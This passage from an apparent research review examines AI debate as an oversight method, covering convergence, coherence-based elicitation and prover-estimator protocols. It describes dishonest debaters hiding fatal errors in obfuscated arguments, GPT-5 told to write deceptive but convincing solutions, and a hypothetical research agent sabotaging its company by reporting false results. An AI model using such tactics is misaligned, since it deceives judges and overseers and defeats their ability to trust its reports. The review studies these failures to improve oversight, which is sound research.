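But a single retry isn't enough to show that an answer is stable. Of the cases that didn't change in the private retry, 33% changed when the other answers were visible, compared with the 37% of all cases that had changed in the private retry. The cases that hadn't changed were presumably less likely to change than average, so seeing the other answers probably caused some of the later changes. A second private retry would show how many would have happened anyway.

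A controlled test gives better evidence that other copies' answers affect a copy's own. For 250 questions that a copy had first answered wrongly, the team made up the answers of four other copies and varied how many were correct. The copy's accuracy was 5.6% when none of the made-up answers was correct, 14.0% with one correct, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* had earlier reported a similar pattern in ordinary debates between different models, where a model was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other model agreed with it.

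Arguments can persuade the copies as well as numbers can, even when the arguments are false. In another test, on cases chosen because the copies seemed easy to mislead, GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 64% of the time when it saw only the answer and 87% of the time when it also saw a plausible false explanation. The explanation also raised the rate from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus.

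Models also vary greatly in how stable their answers are without a debate. On MMLU-Pro, a request to reconsider changed 12% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers and 74% of Qwen3-Plus's. Qwen3-Plus changed only 48% when it saw other copies' answers. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen asked each model to judge moral dilemmas alone, GPT matched its first verdict from the debates about 86% of the time, and Gemini about 54%. Some of Gemini's apparent willingness to compromise may therefore have been instability, although the solo prompt was different.

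Agreement can also grow without an exchange, as Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, found with seven different models that judged whether pieces of code were correct. Each model first judged alone, and Shu then compared several versions of the next round on the same 280 pieces of code:

| What each model received | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| Only the code (first verdict) | 43.2% |
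| A request for a second careful look | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock explanations | 78.2% |
| The other models' real verdicts | 89.6% |
| Their real verdicts and reasoning | 93.9% |

Having the models look again without debate produced about 80% of the increase that debate did, presumably because they share standards that they apply more consistently on a second reading. Seeing the others' reasoning as well as their verdicts added only 4.3 points to the effect of seeing the verdicts alone. But the verdicts did affect the direction of change. Even when they were random, about 90% of changes went towards the majority shown.

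Shu continued the debate for three rounds. Among the 291 pieces of code with usable verdicts in every round, the share with unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% in the first round, then to 98.6% and 99.3%. The share of individual verdicts that changed in each round fell from 11.8% to 0.7% and then 0.1%, so these debates settled. The majority's accuracy rose only slightly, from 91.8% to 92.4%. The majority was wrong on 24 pieces of code before the debate, 8 of them unanimously, and on 22 afterwards, all unanimously.

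These figures come mostly from easy cases. Shu dropped any piece of code for which a model's response contained no readable verdict, and this removed more than half of the original 600. The models had disagreed much more about the dropped pieces, so the experiment can't show whether debates about the hardest cases would settle as quickly.

### Which kind of convergence did they measure?

| Experiment | Format | What the researchers recorded | Sense of convergence |
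|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Fixed sides | The judge's choice at the end | Verdict, but not whether it had settled |
| Rennard and colleagues | Fixed sides | A neutral copy's rating before and after | Verdict, but not whether it had settled |
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen | Consensus | Agreement and changes of verdict | Agreement |
| Choi and colleagues | Consensus | Accuracy after each round | None directly |
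| Hu and colleagues | Consensus | Agreement and the number of correct debaters | Agreement, and a distribution of scores |
| Hao and colleagues | Consensus | Changes of answer after one exchange | None directly |
| Shu | Consensus | Unanimity and changes in each round | Agreement |

None of these teams tested whether the text or the distribution over argument pairs stopped changing. They also didn't study convergence in training, since their debaters didn't learn from one debate to the next. The results, including the order effects, neither confirm nor refute the sampling theory, because it predicts how often pairs of arguments occur, and the experiments recorded who won or which verdict the models accepted.

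The convergence check described earlier, which compares debates with different openings, would need longer debates than those in Carro or Rennard, where debaters spoke at most three times.

The product-of-marginals prediction is easier to check because Carro and colleagues ran simultaneous debates and published their data. Someone could label each argument by topic and count how often the topics match within same-round pairs and within staggered pairs. The theory predicts more matches in the staggered pairs, though the debaters' memory of earlier rounds may narrow the difference.

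## Is a debate that has settled more likely to be true?

Settling doesn't by itself make the outcome of a debate more likely to be true. In Qiu and colleagues' model, the outcome is one argument for P and one against it, and it doesn't include a judgment of which side is right.

The coherence of the two arguments doesn't show whether P is true. In a debate about "P is false", the debaters answer the same two questions with the sides exchanged, so the same two arguments are equally coherent in both debates. High coherence shows only that the arguments fit together.

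### Adding a verdict

The obvious repair is a third context, "Is P true?", whose answer v is yes or no. The coherence of all three answers is then

log2 p(a, b, v) = log2 p(a, b) + log2 p(v | a, b).

The added term measures how confident the model is in the verdict after reading both arguments. The model that wrote the arguments now also judges them. The sampler redraws the verdict as well as the arguments, and each copy sees the current verdict when it replies.

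At β = 1, a debate doesn't change how often the model answers yes, just as it doesn't change how often a copy makes each argument in the long run. If the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time when asked directly, 60% of settled debates on that question will reach the correct verdict.

At a higher β, the share of debates that end in yes is proportional to

p(yes)^β × Σ p(a, b | yes)^β,

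where the sum runs over all pairs of arguments. The first factor exaggerates the model's initial leaning. The second is larger when a yes comes with a few predictable arguments than when it comes with many equally likely ones.

Suppose that P is true and the model answers yes 60% of the time. The table compares two cases. In the first, the same number of pairs of arguments lead to a yes as to a no. In the second, ten pairs lead to a yes and two to a no. In both cases, pairs that lead to the same answer are equally likely.

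| β | Correct verdicts, same number of pairs | Correct verdicts, ten pairs for yes and two for no |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 4 | 84% | 4% |

In the first case, a higher β increases the probability of the answer the model already thinks is more likely. This helps because the model leans towards the correct answer. If it had leaned towards the wrong one, its accuracy would have fallen from 40% to 16% at β = 4. In the second case, the model starts out leaning towards the correct verdict, but the debate reverses this because the arguments for the wrong verdict are more predictable.

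Different wordings of one argument count as separate arguments here, so they split the probability that a single wording would get. This puts a truth that people explain in many ways at a disadvantage against a falsehood that people usually explain in the same words. Qiu and colleagues point out that a model which treats "yes" and "yeah" as equivalent will give them similar probabilities, but this doesn't remove the disadvantage, because the two words still split the total.

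The answer therefore depends on the model's prior, the probabilities it had before the debate. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same limit, that a model refining its own answers can't create information it doesn't already have. The case for coherence has to be that a model's probabilities, taken together, are a better guide to the truth than its separate answers.

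### The case from description length

Qiu and colleagues make that case for large sets of questions, where the most coherent set of answers is again the one with the shortest description. If a hundred answers follow from one rule, the first few make the rest predictable, so their description is shorter than that of a hundred unrelated answers, each memorized separately. The hope is that short descriptions capture patterns that also hold for new questions.

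They support this with a bound from statistical learning theory. Suppose that somebody knows the correct answers to N questions, chosen at random from the full set. Let α_train be the share of these that a set of answers gets right, α its share of correct answers on all the questions, and χ its coherence. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|α − α_train| ≤ √[(−2χ + log2 e + log2(1/δ)) / (2N)]

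for every possible set of answers at once.

For one set of answers chosen in advance, a large gap between the two accuracies is unlikely, and it becomes exponentially less likely as N grows. But there are so many possible sets that some will score well on the sample by luck. The proof of such a bound therefore divides the permitted chance of failure, δ, among the sets in proportion to their prior probability. Coherent sets have higher prior probability than incoherent ones, so they get larger shares and narrower margins of error.

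For a coherence of −100 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 32 percentage points with 1,000 labelled questions and 10 points with 10,000. The margin applies in both directions. Coherence makes the score on the labelled questions a more reliable guide to the score on the others, but it doesn't make either score high. A coherent set of answers that gets 20% of the labelled questions right is probably bad on the others too.

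### Theorem 5.5 and its limits

The length of a description depends on which prior assigns the probabilities. Theorem 5.5 concerns the choice of prior when someone picks the set of answers with the best score on the labelled questions, minus a penalty for description length. For a prior P and any distribution Q over sets of answers, the accuracy of the chosen set is, with probability 1 − δ, at least about

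E_Q[α] − √(2 log2(1/δ) / N) − √(2 / (N log2(1/δ))) × (H(Q) + KL(Q‖P)).

E_Q[α] is the average accuracy of answers drawn from Q. The entropy H(Q) is the average number of bits needed to encode such an answer with the best possible code, and KL(Q‖P) is the average number of extra bits needed if the code was designed for P instead. Qiu and colleagues print H(Q) with the opposite sign, but their proof gives the sign used here.

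Only the KL term depends on the prior P, so the bound is highest when P is as close as possible to Q. If Q is the process that generates correct answers, the best prior is the closest available approximation to that process. They argue that the closest approximation is a pretrained language model, because it has learned from the largest and most representative sample.

Qiu and colleagues caution that the theorem identifies the prior that maximizes a lower bound on accuracy, and a method with the best lower bound needn't be the most accurate. One can weaken any valid bound by subtracting something from it, then find a method that is optimal for the weaker bound. They also note that the theorem covers only the worst outcomes, because it requires log2(1/δ) to be much larger than the average description length. They did not compare coherence with other ways of penalizing complicated answers,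 and they call that comparison the most important next step.

The requirement on δ is demanding. If the correct answers take 100 bits to describe and "much larger" means ten times as large, the permitted failure probability is 2^−1000. The first square root alone then exceeds 1 unless there are more than 2,000 labelled questions, so with fewer the theorem guarantees nothing. With 200,000 questions, this term lowers the bound by 10 percentage points. A prior that is 10 bits closer to the truth raises the bound by only 0.1 points, so the choice of prior has little effect on the guarantee where the theorem applies.

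The guarantee ensures nothing about a debate, because nobody supplies labelled answers and so N is zero. Accuracy is also undefined for most of what the debate produces, since "Why is P correct?" has no correct answer when P is false.

Qiu and colleagues reply that labelled data enters through the prior, since the model has already learned from its training text. They conjecture that maximizing coherence under a trained prior is equivalent to balancing accuracy against description length, if the number of unlabelled questions is right. They acknowledge that their argument is heuristic. It also relies on the training text being a source of correct answers, but much of that text records what people believed, which may be wrong.

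### A story can be coherent and false

The natural objection is that a search for coherence could settle on a conspiracy theory and stay there. A conspiracy theory can be highly coherent. It may explain every piece of evidence, including the lack of evidence, and each of its claims makes the others easier to predict.

Qiu and colleagues answer that a pretrained model starts out giving most such theories a low probability, because it was trained on a vast amount of text that contradicts them. They expect models that reason better to find subtler contradictions. They add that conflict with new observations or ideas has almost always exposed mistaken ideologies, such as the defence of slavery.

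The historical point doesn't apply to a debate between copies, because such a debate adds no new observations. The point about training text is stronger, but it works best against beliefs that few people hold. A common misconception doesn't contradict the training text in the same way, because it is part of that text.

The myth that lightning never strikes the same place twice also implies answers to related questions, such as whether a tree that has been struck is safe to stand under and whether a tall tower still needs its lightning rod after a strike. Suppose a model learned from people who answer these questions in eight ways. Forty percent follow the myth throughout, 30% answer everything correctly, and the other 30% are split equally among six mixtures of right and wrong answers.

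Qiu and colleagues concede that their method needs the truth to fit the prior better than the average response does. More exactly, the correct set of answers must have a higher coherence than the average set drawn from the prior. If it doesn't, they write, the method may settle on something coherent but false. The lightning example meets their condition. The correct answers have a coherence of log2 0.3, or about −1.74, while the average is about −2.35. Yet the myth is still the most coherent set:

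| β | Correct answers | The myth | Muddled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 34% | 60% | 6% |
| 4 | 24% | 76% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 9% | 91% | under 0.1% |

A moderate β helps a little, because it removes muddled answers faster than correct ones. Raising β further shifts probability from the correct set of answers to the one wrong set that is more probable. Being better than average is therefore not enough. The correct set must be the most probable of all for a settled debate at high β to favour the truth.

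This is still a weaker requirement than being right about each question separately. Coherence can favour the truth even when a myth is the more popular answer to every question, provided that believers in the myth contradict one another on the related questions while the people who know better agree. The outcome depends on which group is more consistent, and a group can be consistent for reasons other than being right, such as having all learned the same slogan.

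### Can coherence expose a lie?

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, to score solutions that it could hardly have understood. The problems came from HARDMath, a collection of difficult applied mathematics problems. For each group of about five related problems, GPT-5 wrote either honest solutions or, when told to, solutions that were "incorrect but convincing". Qwen3-0.6B then scored each group in two ways.

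The deceptive solutions scored better than the honest ones on the sum of the log-probabilities that the small model gave to each solution separately. The honest solutions scored better on how much the solutions help to predict one another, measured as the coherence of the whole group minus that sum.

Qiu and colleagues explain that a deceptive solution has to avoid true statements that would expose it. It can look plausible by itself but fit badly with solutions to related problems. They also argue that plausibility across many related contexts is equivalent to truthfulness. The experiment doesn't establish this, since a liar who saw all five problems could use the same false formula in each.

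The score that detected deception was also only one part of coherence, which adds the solutions' separate scores to their gain from being read together. Here the two parts ranked the honest and deceptive solutions in opposite orders. Suppose the honest solutions scored −1,000 separately and gained 100 from being read together, while the deceptive ones scored −900 and gained 50. The honest group would have the larger gain, but the deceptive group would have the higher coherence, −850 against −900. A sampler that maximizes coherence would then select the deceptive solutions.

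For a debate, the corresponding gain is log2 [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))], whose average is the mutual information between the two sides. The gain is a single number for the pair of arguments, so it can't be used to tell which one is dishonest. The HARDMath groups were entirely honest or entirely deceptive, whereas in a debate about a factual question at least one copy has to defend the wrong side. Qiu and colleagues caution that lies written on request may differ from lies a model has learned to tell.

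### Which prior is best?

A second experiment compared three kinds of Qwen3 model as priors: base models trained only to predict text, chat models trained further on human preferences, and reasoning models trained on problems with checkable answers. Eight other models answered open-ended research questions. Qiu and colleagues measured how coherent those answers were under each prior, and correlated this coherence with the eight models' ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two responses.

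Small base, reasoning and chat models performed about equally as priors. As the priors grew, agreement between coherence and the ratings improved most for base models and least for chat models, with reasoning models in between. Qiu and colleagues conclude that training on preferences weakens the link between coherence and accuracy and that training on checkable problems partly restores it, consistent with Theorem 5.5.

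The evidence for this is weak. With only eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 in size to be significant at the 5% level. The ratings also measure what people like, which includes style and helpfulness as well as truth. If chat models are the worst predictors of these ratings despite being trained on human preferences, the differences may have little to do with truthfulness.

Debaters have to follow instructions, so experimenters normally use chat or reasoning models. But if base models are the better priors, the coherence of the models best suited to debate may be the least informative.

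### Searching for coherent verdicts

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) searches for verdicts directly, without arguments. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model a large collection of claims and looked for the set of true and false labels that fitted together best. They scored each set by its mutual predictability, meaning how well the model could predict each label from all the others, minus a penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as true.

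The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It always keeps a change that raises the score. As in simulated annealing, it may also keep a change that doesn't, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues then trained models on the resulting labels. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, accuracy was 90.9%, compared with 92.0% after training on the correct labels. On solutions to school mathematics problems, the figures were 77.0% and 78.1%. Starting the search from entirely wrong labels lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately, so the result didn't depend heavily on the starting labels.

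The correct labels leaked into the TruthfulQA result, so it isn't the test that the lightning example calls for. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues explain in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the consistency rule for this dataset forced all the true answers to a question to share one label and all the false answers to share the other. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers, so the rule requires the model to label them all true or all false. A model that recognizes one obvious error then gets the others right without having to evaluate them.

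The leak may not explain much of the result, because Wen and colleagues found that accuracy fell only moderately without the consistency rule. But TruthfulQA is also limited to misconceptions that somebody had already corrected, and those corrections are probably in the training text. Errors that everybody still shares would be the hardest case for coherence, but no benchmark can include them.

Shrivastava and colleagues, who include Qiu, also found that much simpler methods do nearly as well. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the performance gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. Using the model's own predictions as the next round's examples, after removing contradictions, closed 83–100% of the gap. Random labels contain no information about the truth, so much of the gain on these benchmarks must come from showing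 the model what the task is.

Wen and colleagues also built a task that their method, ICM, was bound to fail. They counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun but didn't tell the model this rule, and ICM did no better than guessing. A search for coherence can recover only a distinction that already comes naturally to the model. Without a consistency rule, the search may also give every claim the same label, because those labels are the most predictable. This happened almost every time on a dataset that compared the helpfulness of two responses.

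### When something else is more salient than truth

The sun is a distinction that the model would never draw on its own. The opposite problem is a distinction that is more salient to the model than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested for this problem with a range of methods. In place of ICM, it used a method that takes less compute, which feeds a model's predictions back to it as examples.

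In one test, the model had to tell a correct solution to a mathematics problem from an incorrect one, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suspect that the methods pick up on agreement because it is more salient to models than punctuation or grammar.

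The methods failed more seriously on political statements. When the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, almost every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Consistently dividing such statements into left and right is a coherent way to label them, but it doesn't show which are correct. A debate with a third context could likewise settle on a verdict based on which party usually makes the claim.

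Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with statements about what society ought to value, which have no agreed answer. The methods were about as confident about the statements as about the mathematics, so their confidence did not show when they had failed. The researchers also tried combining several methods and adding training on easier labelled tasks, but neither solved the problem reliably. They warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where nobody has the correct answers.

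### Too much coherence

Even if coherence and truth go together at first, pushing coherence higher may separate them. Qiu and colleagues sometimes saw answers become unnatural after many rounds, although the answers remained informative and scored well on automated tests. They describe two ways in which optimization could go too far:

- The prior may differ slightly from what people want. They expect this to do little harm to accuracy, but if the prior is also what keeps the answers readable or safe, optimization can exploit the difference until those qualities are lost.
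- The unlabelled questions may outnumber the relevant examples in the model's training. The answers can then fit one another while losing touch with the evidence, and the loss of accuracy has no limit.

A debate has only two or three contexts, so they won't outnumber much. But the second problem also arises when the questions have little connection to anything the model learned in training. This could be true of a debate about a new scientific problem, which is the kind of question people would most want help with.

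Accuracy also rises and then falls in related methods. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning in which a model supplies its own reward. Some versions reward answers that agree with the majority of the model's attempts, and others reward confidence. One uses the probability of the whole answer, which for a single question is coherence without the logarithm. He and colleagues show that all these methods sharpen the model's initial preferences. In every version, accuracy improved at first and later collapsed. When it collapsed depended mainly on how well the model's confidence had matched correctness at the start.

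Training on small sets of questions avoided the collapse, even when all of the model's initial majority answers were wrong. Early results from He and colleagues also suggest that a model can keep improving for longer when it is rewarded by checking its answers on problems where checking is easier than solving. Unlike agreement among the model's own outputs, such a check can reject an answer however confident the model is.

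To prevent over-optimization, Qiu and colleagues suggest the early stopping and moderate β already mentioned, using fewer questions, and searching for the best settings. The search requires a way to measure accuracy or readability, which may not exist for the questions that matter most. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on the helpfulness dataset, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, below chance, before the run had finished labelling 256 examples. They could tell when accuracy peaked only because they had the correct labels.

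## What does convergence offer someone who oversees AI by debate?

Convergence makes the outcome of a debate depend less on how the debate opened, but it doesn't protect an overseer against errors that both copies make. It also doesn't ensure that the judge's verdict has settled, or that debaters whose play is stable are honest.

### What the judge gains

The convergence theorem of Qiu and colleagues holds for every starting pair, so whoever chooses the opening argument gradually loses influence over what the judge reads. In the two-topic debate at β = 1, the copies take turns and keep to their opponent's topic 90% of the time. The judge reads only the latest round and favours closing the street whenever the copy that supports closure argues from safety. If a person makes that copy open with safety, every judge favours closure after round 1, but only 50.9% do after round 10. This protection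 against a chosen opening is weaker at high β, where the opening can matter for thousands of rounds, and it may disappear if the copies read the whole transcript.

Unlike two separate essays, a later exchange also shows the judge an objection together with an answer to it, because each side has to respond to what the other argued. In the sampling theory, however, this answer is one the model is likely to give, not necessarily a good one. The strongest objection may also be one that the model rarely produces.

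Convergence can also help an overseer decide when to stop a debate. Once the distribution over pairs is stationary, another round may change what one judge reads, but not how often judges across many debates read each argument. Convergence doesn't show whether a particular debate has already produced the decisive point.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) gives a stopping rule for a single debate. The rule assumes that each argument is independent evidence, so that the arguments' effects on the judge's log odds add up, and that debaters use their strongest arguments first. Suppose the judge favours one side by 4 bits (odds of 16 to 1), three rounds remain, and the losing side's last argument was worth 1 bit. The losing side can gain at most 3 bits, so the judge can stop. The rule suits debates that weigh pros and cons, such as one over which of two cars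 to buy. It fails if a rebuttal can cancel an argument that the judge has already counted.

### Errors that both copies share

If a debate settles without either copy raising an objection, there may be no good objection, or the model may be unable to detect one. Suppose a model detects half of all flaws each time it reads an argument. If it has an even chance of detecting any given flaw on each reading, ten readings will miss that flaw only about once in a thousand times. But if it always detects the same half, ten readings will miss as many flaws as one.

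Choi and colleagues' voting experiments suggest that copies of a model sometimes fail on the same questions and sometimes on different ones. With Qwen2.5-7B, a vote among five copies raised accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. The gain would have been about 14 points if the copies had made independent errors on equally hard questions, so they must often have failed on the same ones. In arithmetic, though, the vote corrected nearly all of the individual mistakes, so the copies' mistakes were mostly different. Copies of Llama 3.1 8B gained about as much from voting as they would have if their errors were independent.

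An overseer could measure how often the copies miss the same errors by planting known errors in sound arguments and running several debates about each. If the copies miss an error every time, more rounds or debates won't help, and the overseer needs a different model or a person to look for errors of that kind. This test covers only the kinds of error the overseer can think of.

A correct verdict may not be enough either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can lead the judge to the right answer with accurate statements while choosing facts that encourage a particular interpretation. That interpretation may then influence the judge's later decisions.

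### When the judge's verdict keeps changing

Kovařík and Carey studied whether the judge's verdict settles in a simplified game called feature debate. The debaters take turns revealing true facts about the world, and the judge updates correctly on each one but has time for only a limited number. Even under these favourable conditions, the verdict can change after every statement.

For example, a debate might concern whether an odd number of ten switches are on. The judge believes that each switch has a 1% chance of being on, but in fact all ten are. As the debaters reveal them one at a time, the judge's belief changes as follows:

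| Switches revealed | Judge's probability that the number is odd |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 1 | 92% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 3 | 93% |
| 8 | 2% |
| 9 | 99% |
| 10 | 0% |

The judge becomes more confident as the debate goes on, but keeps changing sides. A judge who stopped after nine switches would be 99% sure of the wrong answer. This is an extreme case, because ten switches would almost never all be on if the judge's 1% estimate were right. Kovařík and Carey note that this behaviour could become normal with a biased judge.

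A steady verdict can also mislead. If each switch has an even chance of being on, the judge stays at exactly 50% through nine statements and becomes certain only at the tenth.

The verdict can also settle on the wrong answer. Suppose the question is whether twenty switches are all on. Each switch again has an even chance of being on, and each debater can make ten statements. All twenty are on, but the honest debater can reveal only ten while its opponent talks about something else. The judge ends up giving the truth a probability of about 0.1%, whoever speaks last. In general, Kovařík and Carey show that a feature debate reaches the truth if each debater can make as many statements as there are relevant facts. With one statement fewer, the result can be as wrong as possible.

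Real judges don't update so carefully. *Jagged Judges* (2026) put model judges under increasing pressure to change their verdicts on questions such as whether a text was toxic. At the first five levels of pressure, 56–63% of the changes were away from the correct label, and at the sixth, 70% were. The experiment used challenges to a judge rather than debates, but it shows that a judge who changes its mind after an objection isn't necessarily correcting an error.

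People may judge debates better than weaker AI models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared judges' beliefs before and after debates, to separate the effect of the debate from what the judges already knew. People corrected their judgments, but the results for weaker language models ranged from significant improvements to losses of accuracy. An overseer who replaces human judges with a weaker model to save money may therefore lose the benefit of the debate.

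### Why stable play can be dishonest

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski asks when a judge could trust debaters at equilibrium. Demski starts by assuming that every bad argument has a defeater, an explanation that would show a person what is wrong with it. Defeaters can themselves be bad arguments, and then they have defeaters too.

Demski proposes a game in which the human judges each statement as it is made. A debater gains 1 point for a convincing refutation of the previous statement, and the debater who made that statement loses 2. A debater who concedes loses no more points. If the opponent refutes a dishonest reply with probability q, the reply has an expected value of 1 − 2q, so it is better than conceding only if q is below one half. If the penalty were 1 point, the expected value would be 1 − q, and a dishonest reply would never leave a debater worse off than conceding.

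Honesty is an equilibrium in this game because each debater expects the other to expose a lie. But there may also be dishonest equilibria. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah considered the case where honest arguments also have convincing but false rebuttals. Every statement can then be rebutted, nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty, and whoever speaks last may win. Demski agreed and conceded that this weakened the case for the scoring rule.

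Shah makes honesty the only equilibrium by assuming that some honest arguments have no convincing dishonest reply and that debates last long enough to reach them. Demski has the weaker hope that honest defeaters are easier to find during training, but doesn't show that they are. An overseer also can't infer honesty from an early concession, because a debater might concede to a false argument if it expects its opponent to answer any honest reply with another convincing lie.

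A further difficulty is that a defeater may exist that neither debater can find. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They had found it in experiments in which people debated and judged physics questions, such as how a melting iceberg affects the water level. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

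Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a number chosen to be extremely hard to factor. The honest debater uses a test that shows the number has prime factors without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. In the earlier prime-counting example, the opponent could always identify the half with the wrong count. Here both debaters know there is an error, but neither can direct the judge to it.

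Barnes and Christiano describe how to build such arguments for ordinary questions. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if its answer were correct and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. It assumes the subclaim, then defends it in the same way. After many steps, the debater is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

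The result looks to a judge like a complicated but sound argument. If one step in a thousand is wrong and the judge checks twenty at random, the judge will find no error in 98% of debates. Verdicts across many debates could therefore be very stable and almost always wrong.

Barnes and Christiano designed one of their stopping rules to prevent debaters from returning to the same point forever. Each debater had to give up a little of its score to continue, and the debate ended when neither would. An honest debater who doesn't know where the flaw in its opponent's argument is has little reason to give up points, so the debate can end with the false claim intact.

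### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, address this problem by no longer requiring the opponent to locate the flaw. A prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and an estimator says only how likely each is to be true. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. The prover says whether the original claim is true or false.
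2. The estimator gives a probability that it is true. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or no, and the prover earns a small reward if this matches its answer.
3. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and offers a few subclaims that together settle the claim.
4. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
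5. A random draw from those probabilities gives each subclaim an answer, and these answers imply an answer to the current claim, which counts as 1 for true and 0 for false. The prover gains the difference between this answer and the estimator's earlier probability if the difference is in the direction it named, and loses that amount if it isn't.
6. The prover chooses one subclaim, and steps 3 to 5 repeat for that subclaim.
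7. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and the prover gains or loses according to how this judgment compares with the estimator's probability.

The estimator receives the negative of each reward. Both players therefore have reason to be consistent from round to round, and a human has to judge only the last claim.

For example, this defeats an obfuscated argument that needs ten subclaims to be true when exactly one is false and nobody knows which. The estimator gives the whole argument a probability of zero and each subclaim a probability of 90%. The prover picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, and a human checks it. The prover gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average it gains nothing.

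If all ten subclaims are true, an honest prover gains 0.1 every time against the same estimator. But this is small compared with the estimator's error of 1 on the whole argument. The protocol therefore has to multiply rewards by ten each round, so that a small error late in the debate outweighs a large one earlier.

How fast the rewards must grow depends on how stable the argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10. A claim about what most studies show is more stable. If two thirds of the studies support a drug, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are.

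The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of rounds after which the decomposition reaches claims that a human can judge. If an honest prover can answer all its own subclaims and its decomposition is ρ-stable, then on nearly all questions

expected reward ≥ 1 / ρ^(d+1),

however powerful the estimator is. And for any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator of limited size for which

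average reward ≤ (share of correct answers) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that can be made smaller by allowing a larger estimator. Apart from that margin, a prover that is right 80% of the time earns at most 80% as much as an honest one is sure of.

The second part doesn't require stability. When the only available decomposition is unstable, the protocol may reject a true claim, but a good estimator can still stop a dishonest prover from gaining from a false one. The need for stability could rule out many mathematical proofs, which often depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking those with proof software and leaving less exact claims to debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which develops a newer protocol, describes the earlier guarantee as limited to problems with sufficiently stable decompositions.

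A second theorem connects these rewards to convergence. It concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then gives its best response. If the prover commits first and the assumptions hold on all but a small share of questions, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε in every approximate equilibrium, where ε sets how closely the conditions must hold.

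With ρ = 4, d = 5 and ε = 0.05, the theorem guarantees only that more than 75% of answers are correct. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/4,096, and η has to be a twentieth of that. The bound on the estimator's size, measured in calls to the prover, grows with 1/η², which is about 6.7 billion here. Practical estimators might be far smaller, but the proof doesn't show that they would be.

The proof also shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not how to train one or whether training would find one. It constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several updates to the estimator for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces something close to a best response.

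They suggest that an overseer can tell from the prover's average reward whether training has succeeded. But a high reward is good evidence only if the estimator is strong, because a prover can earn one by exploiting a weak estimator, as happened in Guan and Hou's experiment with small models.

The current version of the theorem dates from July 2026. An earlier version mistakenly defined stability using conditional probabilities instead of the probability of each subclaim by itself. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error.

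### What a safety case requires of training

To make a safety case, a developer argues from evidence that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The argument has four main claims:

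- Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
- At such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in only a small share of cases.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low during deployment.
- The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with that few errors.

The first claim is about the model's weights, so a transcript in which both sides have stopped finding new points is not evidence for it. Buhl and colleagues divide the claim into three parts: that suitable models exist, that training has reached a local equilibrium, and that this equilibrium is approximately global. At a local equilibrium, neither debater can do better by changing its strategy slightly, although a very different strategy might help.

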